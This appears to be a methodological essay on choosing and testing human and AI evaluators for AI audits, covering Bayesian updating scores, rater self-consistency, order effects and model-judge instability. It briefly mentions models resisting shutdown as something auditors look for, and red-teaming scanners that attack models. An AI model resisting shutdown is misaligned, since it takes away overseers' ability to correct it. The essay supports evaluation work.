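Suppose a file asks whether a model's high score on a hacking test came from leaked questions. It says that leaks explained the score in 20 of 100 similar audits. The candidate then reads three documents:

| Document | Frequency if there was a leak | Frequency if there was no leak | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does far better on old questions than on new ones | 60% | 20% | 3 |
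| A search of the training data finds no copies of the questions | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| The model completes half-quoted questions word for word | 40% | 10% | 4 |

The starting odds are 0.25. The documents change them to 0.75, then 0.375, then 1.5, so the correct answers are about 43%, 27% and 60%.

Finn answers 45%, 45% and 75%. The table compares him with three imaginary candidates who make other mistakes. Gia ignores the base rate and starts from even odds, Hugo reacts half as strongly as he should, and Iris reacts one and a half times as strongly as she should. The errors are calculated with the log-odds formula given earlier. A positive error means the candidate's estimate after that document was too high, given their estimate before it.

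| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 27% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | 45% | 45% | 75% | +0.09 | +0.69 | −0.09 |
| Gia | 75% | 60% | 86% | +1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugo | 30% | 23% | 38% | −0.55 | +0.35 | −0.69 |
| Iris | 57% | 31% | 79% | +0.55 | −0.35 | +0.69 |

Finn handled both incriminating documents almost perfectly and ignored the reassuring one. A test that scored only final answers would miss this, because Finn and Iris finish at 75% and 79% for different reasons. Comparing each answer with the correct percentage would also mislead, because Finn's earlier mistake makes his last answer 15 points too high even though he read the last document well.

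One file can't show why Finn ignored the search. He may distrust reassuring evidence from developers, or he may resist anything that contradicts his current view. To tell these apart, the designer needs other files in which the reassuring documents come first and an alarming one contradicts them. If Finn ignores the alarming document too, he is probably resisting whatever contradicts his current view.

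The average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, is a reasonable overall score. Finn has the best of the four, 0.29, but Finn's habit of ignoring contrary evidence might do more damage in an audit than Hugo's general caution. The designer should therefore also report average signed errors separately for supporting and opposing documents, and for weak and strong ones.

A small change in probability near 0% or 100% is much larger in log-odds than the same change near 50%, and an answer of 100% gives an infinite score. To limit both problems, the designer can restrict answers to between 1% and 99% and choose documents that keep the correct answers between roughly 10% and 90%.

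### How many files are enough

A candidate's score on one file depends heavily on luck, such as whether they misread a sentence, so a test needs several files. If scores on one file correlate at r with scores on another, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k files:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 0.2, which is a guess that a pilot would have to check.

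| Files | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The early files help most. Going from one file to ten raises reliability by 0.51, while the next ten add 0.12. If r turned out to be 0.1, ten files would give a reliability of 0.53.

Low reliability also hides any link with job performance. If the true correlation between updating skill and the quality of someone's audits were 0.5, scores from one file would correlate with audit quality at only about 0.22, and scores from ten files at about 0.42. An organisation that tried only one file might find almost no relationship and abandon a useful measure.

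The formula assumes that files are equally informative and that luck on one is unrelated to luck on another. Three documents in the same file don't count as three files, because someone who misunderstands the case will probably misread all of them. Candidates should work on the same files, or on sets that a pilot has shown to be equally hard. If a file takes six minutes, a candidate can finish ten in an hour, which seems enough to reject clearly poor updaters but not to choose between two good ones.

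### Scoring the reasons

A sentence of explanation after each answer could show why Finn ignored the search. It is easy to collect, but someone or something has to grade it. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to score forecasters' explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning. The combined score correlated at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. When they averaged scores over at least ten explanations by the same person, the correlation with that person's accuracy was 0.51, so a screen needs many explanations for the same reason that it needs many files. In a separate dataset, collected after the language model's training data ended, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.46.

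The human ratings mentioned earlier correlated at 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the language model's scores on the same part of the tournament. Length correlated at 0.62 with the human ratings but had almost no relation to whether a forecast was accurate. The language model's scores had an advantage because the researchers used known outcomes to decide how much weight to give each pattern. An organisation without outcomes would have to use these forecasting weights, which may not suit audits.

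If candidates don't give numbers, a grader can score how they revise their answers. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a scale for medical cases that would be easy to adapt. A score of 1 means the answer ignores important new evidence or moves the wrong way, and a 2 means it recognises the evidence but substantially overreacts or underreacts. A 3 means it moves the right way without properly accounting for the prior or the strength of the evidence, and a 4 means the size of the change is only slightly off. The rubric also penalises counting related findings twice. It is coarser than log-odds, and graders still need to know roughly how far the answer should have moved.

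### Testing AI models as candidates

Evaluators that are models are easier to test in one respect. They can work through hundreds of files in every possible order, so reliability is rarely the problem. But the designer has to decide how to present the files. At each stage, the model can either see all the evidence so far in a new prompt or receive one more document in a continuing conversation that includes its earlier answers.

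*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats using coin flips. Seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters received the results of up to 100 flips of a biased coin and gave the probability of heads on the next one. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct answer is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smallest models sometimes gave visibly different answers in the two formats, so a designer should test with the format the model will be given in practice.

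*BayesBench* also found a similar gap between judging states and forecasting. In one task, models had to identify which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In another task, models judged disputes from one party's account and became biased towards that party when they talked with them instead of just reading the same evidence. A model that audits a developer by interviewing its staff could become biased in the same way.

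Updating on news is harder than updating on coin flips. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compared how models and a crowd revised their forecasts, using EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs, each with a forecasting question from the website Metaculus and a news item. The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, matched the direction of the crowd's revision (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases when they stated probabilities, and they generally changed their forecasts too little. Adding earlier news or the crowd's forecast to what the models saw didn't consistently help.

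The design may explain part of this poor result. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report a shift as small as two percentage points, but the study counted any movement by the crowd as a change. When asked only whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The models are also small and old by current standards, so EvolveCast is more useful as a method than as evidence about today's evaluators.

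Stronger models still struggle to revise their probabilities by the right amount. On the biological hypotheses, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times out of four. Yet their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%. Models in general also overreacted to individual findings. Further training that rewarded good Brier scores largely fixed the calibration of a smaller open model. When the researchers trained a version on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its discrimination did not. A model that passes a screen in one subject may therefore fail to tell true claims from false ones in another.

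A second model can grade the process when no answer key exists. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live questions. Attempts that contained reasoning errors, such as unsupported jumps in probability, reached the right outcome about as often as attempts without them, so outcomes on a small set of questions would not have identified the careless agents.

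The researchers then had a model grade each stage of an agent's research without knowing the outcome. The grader gave 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria in each of five areas: search, handling of evidence, inferences, probabilities, and the agent's record of its findings. Leaving a forecast unchanged was acceptable if the research gave no reason to revise it. Inventing a fact cancelled all credit for the stage. When the researchers trained an agent called DeepForecaster to earn high grades, its Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale) improved from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. A second training method using the same grades reached only 0.176.

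These results suggest that the grades measure something that matters for accuracy. They also support grading every stage, since agents gained less from training when they got a single grade for their whole research process. But training an agent on the grades is different from using them to choose between agents, and nobody has yet shown that the agents with the best grades are the most accurate.

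## Telling revision from inconsistency in raters and auditors

People sometimes change their answers without having learned anything. A rater who calls a chatbot's reply harmless on Monday and harmful on Friday may have spotted something, or may just have been less patient the second time. A staged-evidence test counts every change of answer as a response to the latest document, so a selector who can't tell revision from inconsistency will mistake erratic raters for responsive ones.

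### Three ways to repeat an item

The selector can separate noise from revision by showing raters the same items twice. The second time, some items are unchanged, some include a new fact that should matter, and the rest include a new fact that shouldn't. Changes in the ratings of unchanged items measure noise. Changes in the ratings of items with an irrelevant fact also show how far a rater moves just because somebody has added something and seems to expect a reaction.

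Suppose four raters score 60 AI answers for harmfulness from 0 to 10. Two weeks later, they score the same answers again. Twenty are unchanged, 20 come with a chemist's note saying that the instructions in the answer would work, and 20 come with a note about how long the model took to reply. The first three columns show the average size of each rater's score changes, ignoring direction. The last column shows the average signed change after the chemist's note, so increases and decreases offset each other.

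| | Nothing new | Chemist's note | Reply time | Net change after chemist's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Kim | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| Leo | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Mia | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | +2.1 |

After the chemist's note, Kim's scores change about as much as Jack's, but they change almost as much without one. Most of Kim's changes are noise, and they nearly cancel out in the last column. If the noise follows a bell curve, an average over 20 items has a standard error of about 0.5, so +0.3 is no evidence that Kim responded to the chemist.

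A selector who measured only consistency would rank Leo first of the four, even though he ignores the chemist. Mia responds to the chemist as well as Jack does, but she responds nearly as much to the reply time, which shouldn't affect her scores. Only Jack changes his scores in response to the chemist but not the reply time.

The selector should choose at random which answers get which note, and some relevant notes should point towards a lower score. The interval before the repeat also matters, because a short gap makes the repeat partly a test of memory, while a very long one gives raters time to change their minds for good reasons. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier experiments in which raters became less consistent as the gap grew, one with gaps of a week to a month and the other with gaps of minutes to days.

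### How often raters contradict themselves

Few researchers check how often raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it. They then had 16 online workers label 50 texts in each of four tasks and do it again two weeks later. The tasks included deciding whether a text was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. The workers repeated their original label 74.2% of the time. They were no more consistent on offensiveness (74.4%) than on some of the supposedly objective tasks.

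The figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary material, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. The unchanged items are still necessary, because if a selector gave such raters new evidence and 30% of their labels changed, most of those labels might have changed anyway.

Individual workers' consistency ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 labels each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The workers therefore differed little in their true consistency, and a selector would need many repeats to rank people like them.

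Two studies of AI outputs give very different impressions of how consistent raters are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and no repeated score differed from the original by more than one point.

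The second group may not have been much more consistent than the first. If a rater changes an answer from "slightly better" to "about the same", the first study counts that one-point change as a failure to agree, while the second would count it as a near match. Similarity is also probably easier to judge than preference. A selector should therefore record whether each label changed and by how much.

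Safety ratings can vary much more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings that researchers use to study what people want from AI. In one, the same person rated an exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful requests were, and 16.7% of paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

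Rewording is irrelevant evidence, so these raters failed the third condition as well as the first. But the greeting is one of 44 cases that the researchers picked because the scores conflicted, so those cases show how bad inconsistency can get but don't measure how common it is.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Careful raters may see more harm, but someone who gives nearly everything 100 will also look consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. Filtering on consistency could therefore select the strictest raters instead of the most careful ones.

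Experience may make raters more consistent. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four undergraduates marked the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of marks had an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and all four undergraduates were less consistent. But the study had only one instructor, so the difference could be due to that person rather than to experience.

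### Agreement between raters

Selectors more often compare raters with one another, which takes only one round of rating. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this can look high by chance. If two raters each flag 10% of outputs as unsafe, picking at random, they will agree on 82% of outputs, nearly always because both said "safe". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

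kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agree on 86% of outputs, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22. If each flagged half the outputs instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, handles more than two raters and counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement.

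Correcting for chance can lower measured agreement a great deal. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 language models with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The researchers left ties out of raw agreement, and the models' handling of ties probably lowered kappa further. Before comparing two agreement figures, it helps to check that they cover the same items.

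Kappa can also measure how well one person's judgements agree with their own earlier ones. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label each episode's role in the story, then repeat the work after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had written the labelling scheme, kappa was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, compared with 0.47 to 0.73 for the episode boundaries. A study of one expert reading myths is weak evidence about AI auditors, but it suggests testing each part of a judgement separately. An auditor might find the same worrying passages in a transcript each time but classify them differently.

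### What agreement can hide

Raters can agree because they share a mistake, like the preference for longer explanations described earlier. Having them rate the same items again wouldn't expose it, because a stable preference produces similar scores each time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful". A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the organisation meant "emotionally supportive".

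Items with known answers can catch mistakes that raters share. The study of similar answers included pairs in which both answers were identical, so the right score was obvious. Such items mostly catch people who aren't paying attention, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. Harder items are more useful, such as those in JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. When Norman and colleagues also tested their 21 models on JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, a far wider spread than on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human preferences but twentieth at finding the correct answer, so choosing a judge for its agreement with people can mean choosing one that is poor at checking facts.

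Disagreement between raters can also be misleading. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell sharply when a new rater joined two experienced ones. The new rater saw stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30% and 25%. This looks more like a lower threshold for stigma than carelessness. Clearer instructions might fix it, or the raters might hold different values that no instructions would reconcile. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that such differences are informative and that researchers shouldn't discard them by reducing every item to a single label.

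Abercrombie and colleagues suggest finding the cause of disagreement by measuring how often raters agree with each other and how often they repeat their own answers. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. The idea is sensible, but their test didn't support it. Two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The experts also struggled to agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.47 on one task and 0.02 on another.

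I would still use repeated items to protect dissenters. If a rater disagrees with everyone else but gives the same answer twice and can explain why, someone should talk to them before they are removed or a statistical model gives their ratings less weight for presumed errors.

Safety labels often depend on this kind of agreement. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used ten raters per item to judge whether it broke a stated rule. Individual raters matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on model responses. The majority vote matched the labels on 82.7% of model responses, presumably because some individual mistakes cancelled out. But a language model produced the labels, so a mismatch doesn't show that the rater was wrong.

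### Good updating when there is no right answer

Many ratings have no correct answer, but most rest partly on facts. Whether a reply to a grieving user is too blunt is a matter of taste, but a rater can check whether the helpline number in it works. A rater who gave the reply 8 out of 10 and then learns that the helpline number doesn't work should normally lower the score, even though no one can say exactly what the right score is.

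One way to measure this is to ask raters in advance what would change their minds. If a rater says a dead number would lower the score from 8 to 4, then learns that the number is dead and leaves the score at 8, the rater has ignored their own standard. Like the coherence measure described earlier, this can't show whether the rater interprets the evidence well. Stating a rule might also make raters follow it just to look consistent, so the selector should ask about some items only afterwards.

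Another way is to compare people who receive a fact late with people who had it from the start. If the selector assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should give the same ratings on average once they have the same information, whatever their values. If the first group stays closer to its original ratings, its members are still influenced by those ratings, which psychologists call anchoring.

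### Do reviewers move when they should?

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used that comparison on 108 computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. All reviewed the same invented paper, but half saw an animated chart of its main result and the other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and invited them to revise. Because the paper's authors hadn't caused the fault, the reviewers had no reason to punish them for it.

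| | Frozen chart, first score | Same reviewers, revised | Working chart throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were not significantly different from those of people who had seen the working chart throughout, so Liu and colleagues found no evidence of anchoring. This result is more convincing for the quality of evidence than for the overall score. A randomly chosen overall score from the working-chart group was higher than a randomly chosen revised one 50% of the time, counting ties as half, but the margin of error ran from 40% to 61%. That range includes 59%, the figure before revision.

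Only 15 of the 54 reviewers with the frozen chart changed their overall score. Most reviewers had little reason to, because the working chart made a difference of only about half a point on average. A selector can't judge stubbornness from the number of unchanged ratings without knowing how many should have changed.

The same caution applies to real conferences. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, reviewers may change their scores after authors respond in a rebuttal. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared about 73,000 scores from before and after the rebuttal. They found that 81% stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025. The scale discouraged small revisions because it only allowed scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer whose opinion rose by half a point could not record the change.

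The direction of the changes is more revealing. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of scores and lowered about 1%, and the average rose from 4.78 to 5.15. By the martingale rule, a reviewer who expects to raise a score should have given a higher one to begin with. Some of the rise may be justified, since authors can improve their papers in the meantime. Reviewers may also start low to leave room for bargaining.

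The best predictors of a change were the reviewer's first score and the scores of the paper's other reviewers. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10% overall, and by 41 to 48% on the papers that the conference chose for talks. Scores were also more likely to rise after rebuttals that backed their clarifications with evidence. These data can't show how much of the change came from the authors' arguments and how much from reviewers' wish to fit in.

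Experiments on conformity have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers, and a randomised trial at another conference that found no herding in reviewers' discussions. Other people's scores can be evidence, so moving towards them isn't always a fault. But a selector who wants to know whether candidates respond to arguments should hide other people's scores until the candidates have finished.

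### When the order of the evidence changes the conclusion

Financial auditors gather evidence one piece at a time and revise their opinion of a company as they go. If they weigh independent pieces of evidence correctly, the order can't matter, because multiplying likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same product. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model of what people do instead. In a simplified version, for people who give a new answer after each piece of evidence:

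after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after opposing evidence: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Here, s is the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1. Supporting evidence moves a belief part of the way to certainty, and opposing evidence reduces it by part of its current value. Suppose an auditor starts at 50% confidence that a company's controls would prevent serious errors, then reads two reassuring reports and two worrying ones, each with a strength of 0.4.

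| Order | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring reports first | 50% | 70% | 82% | 49% | 30% |
| Worrying reports first | 50% | 30% | 18% | 51% | 70% |

The same four reports leave the auditor at 30% if the worrying ones come last and at 70% if the reassuring ones do. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong reports would cancel out and leave the auditor at 50%. In the model, order matters because a worrying report lowers a confident belief more, taking 33 points off a belief of 82% but only 20 points off one of 50%. Psychologists call this extra influence of the latest evidence a recency effect.

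*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors and explains that it predicts no recency effect when all the evidence points the same way. For example, two supporting reports with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 shrink the gap between belief and certainty to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of its original size in either order. A test in which every document supports the same conclusion therefore can't detect a recency effect.

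Human auditors show recency effects. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors assessed a company's controls from two positive and two negative pieces of evidence, revising their belief after each one. Some saw the positive evidence first and others the negative, and the later evidence had more influence. *Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?* describes an experiment in which 81 auditors judged whether a company could stay in business, and those who read the unfavourable evidence last were less confident in its survival and issued more severe reports.

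*Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that experience seems to reduce the effect. Later evidence sometimes deserves more weight. If two warnings date from last year and two reassurances from last week, the company may have fixed its problems. *“Order Effects” Revisited* separated this from simple recency by comparing dated with undated evidence, and found a recency effect among auditors whose evidence had no dates. A test designer should either date every document or tell candidates that all the documents describe the same moment.

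An AI audit that collects criticisms first and the developer's response last could bias its auditors towards the developer. To test a candidate for this, the selector can shuffle the documents as described earlier and compare the final answers by which kind of document came last. A staged-evidence test requires an answer after every document, which may also cause an error that the candidate wouldn't make when writing one report at the end, so a few files should require only a final answer.

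### Model judges

Language models also give inconsistent verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same chatbot answers ten times. Their verdicts changed even though the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 5 to 10% across the benchmarks. The changes clustered on close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where it ever changed its verdict.

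Most of this noise averaged out when Gemini ranked ten models, and the top places in its ranking never changed between runs. The noisier Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning Gemini did. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should clearly beat the other. Gemini confirmed 12 of these in every run, but only 8 were confirmed by every judge that assessed them.

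The wording of the instructions can also change a verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small, older OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs of answers, at the usual temperature setting. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the model's majority verdict for that pair. In a smaller test, rewriting the instructions without changing their meaning reversed or otherwise changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Yagubyan calculates that 11 runs are enough, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. Extra runs don't remove the effect of wording, because each version of the instructions has its own majority.

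They also don't help with position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues found two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (above 0.95) but depended heavily on position. Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias, while GPT-5.4 favoured one position about 58% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders exposes the bias.

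The choice of judge also affects safety work. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of samples. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a red-teaming program that attacks a model automatically and reports how many attacks succeed. They kept the attacks and responses fixed and replaced Garak's own evaluators, mostly simple rules such as keyword searches, with the model Grok 4.1. Grok and the original evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. Changing the evaluator can therefore change the reported success rate even when the model under attack stays the same.

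Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the responses in those 22 categories to find out which evaluator was right. According to GPT-5.2, Grok was right 89% of the time and Garak's rules 72%, though the rules did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 was itself checked against only one person's labels, those of the paper's first author, which it matched on 93% of 200 responses.

A selector can test model judges under the same three conditions as Jack and Kim. If a judge is as steady as Haiku, almost any change after new evidence is a response to something in the prompt. But Yagubyan's result suggests that the judge could be responding to the altered wording, so the irrelevant notes should match the relevant ones in length and style. Persuasive arguments with no evidence behind them are a harder test, because a judge can mistake them for evidence.

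## What domain expertise adds

Someone who knows nothing about the subject can get full marks on a staged-evidence test if the file states how often each finding occurs. Real evaluations don't come with those frequencies. This is the main reason for preferring experts, and it assumes that nobody can judge the strength of evidence without knowing the subject. Defenders of credentials can also argue that red-teaming is mostly a search for failures, and that a test of belief revision doesn't measure the ability to find them. Some jobs, they can add, require a security clearance, legal standing or a professional who is accountable for mistakes.

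### Knowing what the evidence means

The premise about evidence is correct. Suppose Nora and Owen want to know whether a model could break into a certain program with more time, and both start at 40%. The model's first attempt makes the program crash. Nora has never worked in security. She takes the crash for a botched attack and thinks it is half as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. Owen has worked in security and knows that a crash is often the first sign of a flaw an attacker can exploit. He thinks it is three times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one.

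Nora's probability falls to 25% and Owen's rises to 67%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to their own likelihood ratios, so they would score equally on a measure of coherence, even though Nora moves in the wrong direction.

But a title is weak evidence that someone has this kind of knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. An auditor who looks for signs that a model resists shutdown should know this idea. Some of the other 79% may know it under another name, and many would be excellent at finding a contaminated test. Still, some AI experts are close to beginners in the part of the field that a particular audit concerns.

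Owen's advantage over Nora is compatible with the earlier finding that degrees and self-rated expertise barely correlated with forecasting accuracy. The tournament's questions were about world events that any diligent reader could follow, whereas Owen's advantage comes from something he knows about crashes. A selector can find out whether candidates know such things by asking them.

### Searching for failures

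A red-teamer who never thinks of the right attack gets no evidence to update on. Suppose each attack a specialist tries has a 5% chance of finding a safeguard's flaw, and each attack a generalist tries has a 1% chance. After 50 independent attempts, the specialist has a 92% chance of having found the flaw, and the generalist has a 39% chance. Skill at revising probabilities can't make up for that difference.

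A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when it comes from a better searcher. Suppose the specialist and the generalist both start at 50% that a flaw exists, and both find nothing in 50 attempts. The specialist should drop to 7%, but the generalist only to 38%. A specialist who stays at 50% is ignoring evidence, and a generalist who declares the safeguard sound is overconfident. Red-teamers therefore need to know how good they are at searching, which is a separate skill from searching well.

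The obvious way to measure search skill is to plant flaws in a system and count how many each candidate finds. Nobody seems to have used this test to compare subject specialists with people chosen for their general judgement. For auditors, no published study appears to compare how well specialists and skilled forecasters judge a body of evidence about an AI system. GDPval, for example, had professionals rank finished work but included no generalists for comparison.

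### Clearance and accountability

The premise about clearance and legal standing is also true, but it only establishes who is allowed to do the work, not which of those people would do it best. Someone without clearance can't see classified information about weapons, and so can't check whether a model's answer matches it. If a law reserves an audit opinion for licensed firms, an unlicensed person's opinion won't satisfy it, however accurate.

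Accountability might improve judgement as well as help establish who is to blame, because a professional who can lose a licence has a reason to be careful. It could also make people slower to change their minds, as a public reputation might. An employer can create some accountability outside a licensed profession by recording each evaluator's probabilities under their name.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

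The closest thing to a direct contest between specialists and skilled generalists was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. Most of the superforecasters had earned the name in the geopolitical tournaments described earlier.

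Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the set-up in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 500 people applied as experts, and research assistants checked their backgrounds. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams, and in the fourth each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

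The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. They set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when the shorter-run questions would have answers. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful. Questions about 2050 or 2100 were too far off for such bonuses, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded them for getting close.

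The groups disagreed most about AI. The table gives the final medians from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. About 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters answered.

| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
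| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so specialists don't simply give higher numbers for every danger. The historical record gives everyone roughly the same starting point for natural risks, but people had no such record for AI and had to rely on arguments.

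The exact figures are not very reliable. Karger's team also asked members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers showed people the odds of some known rare events before asking, the median fell to one in 30 million. They did not try this with the specialists or superforecasters, who may be less swayed by the format of a question.

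### Four months of argument

The debate changed very little. In the first stage, the AI specialists' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

In log-odds, the specialists' median fell by 0.72 and the superforecasters' by 0.28, so the superforecasters ended slightly further from the specialists' original position than they began. Karger gives little weight to the convergence between the two groups, partly because participants' forecasts weren't independent and partly because the news that summer could have reassured the specialists.

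This is not necessarily bad updating, because two groups who start far apart, like Ana and Ben, can weigh the same arguments correctly and still disagree. The tournament has no answer key for how much an argument about AI should change anyone's beliefs.

The other group's opinion was also evidence. A superforecaster who considered the AI specialists well informed and unbiased should have moved towards 6% on learning that this was their median. Karger recalls an exchange in which an expert cited a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. They were arguing about a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely informed people are to be worried if the danger is real than if it isn't.

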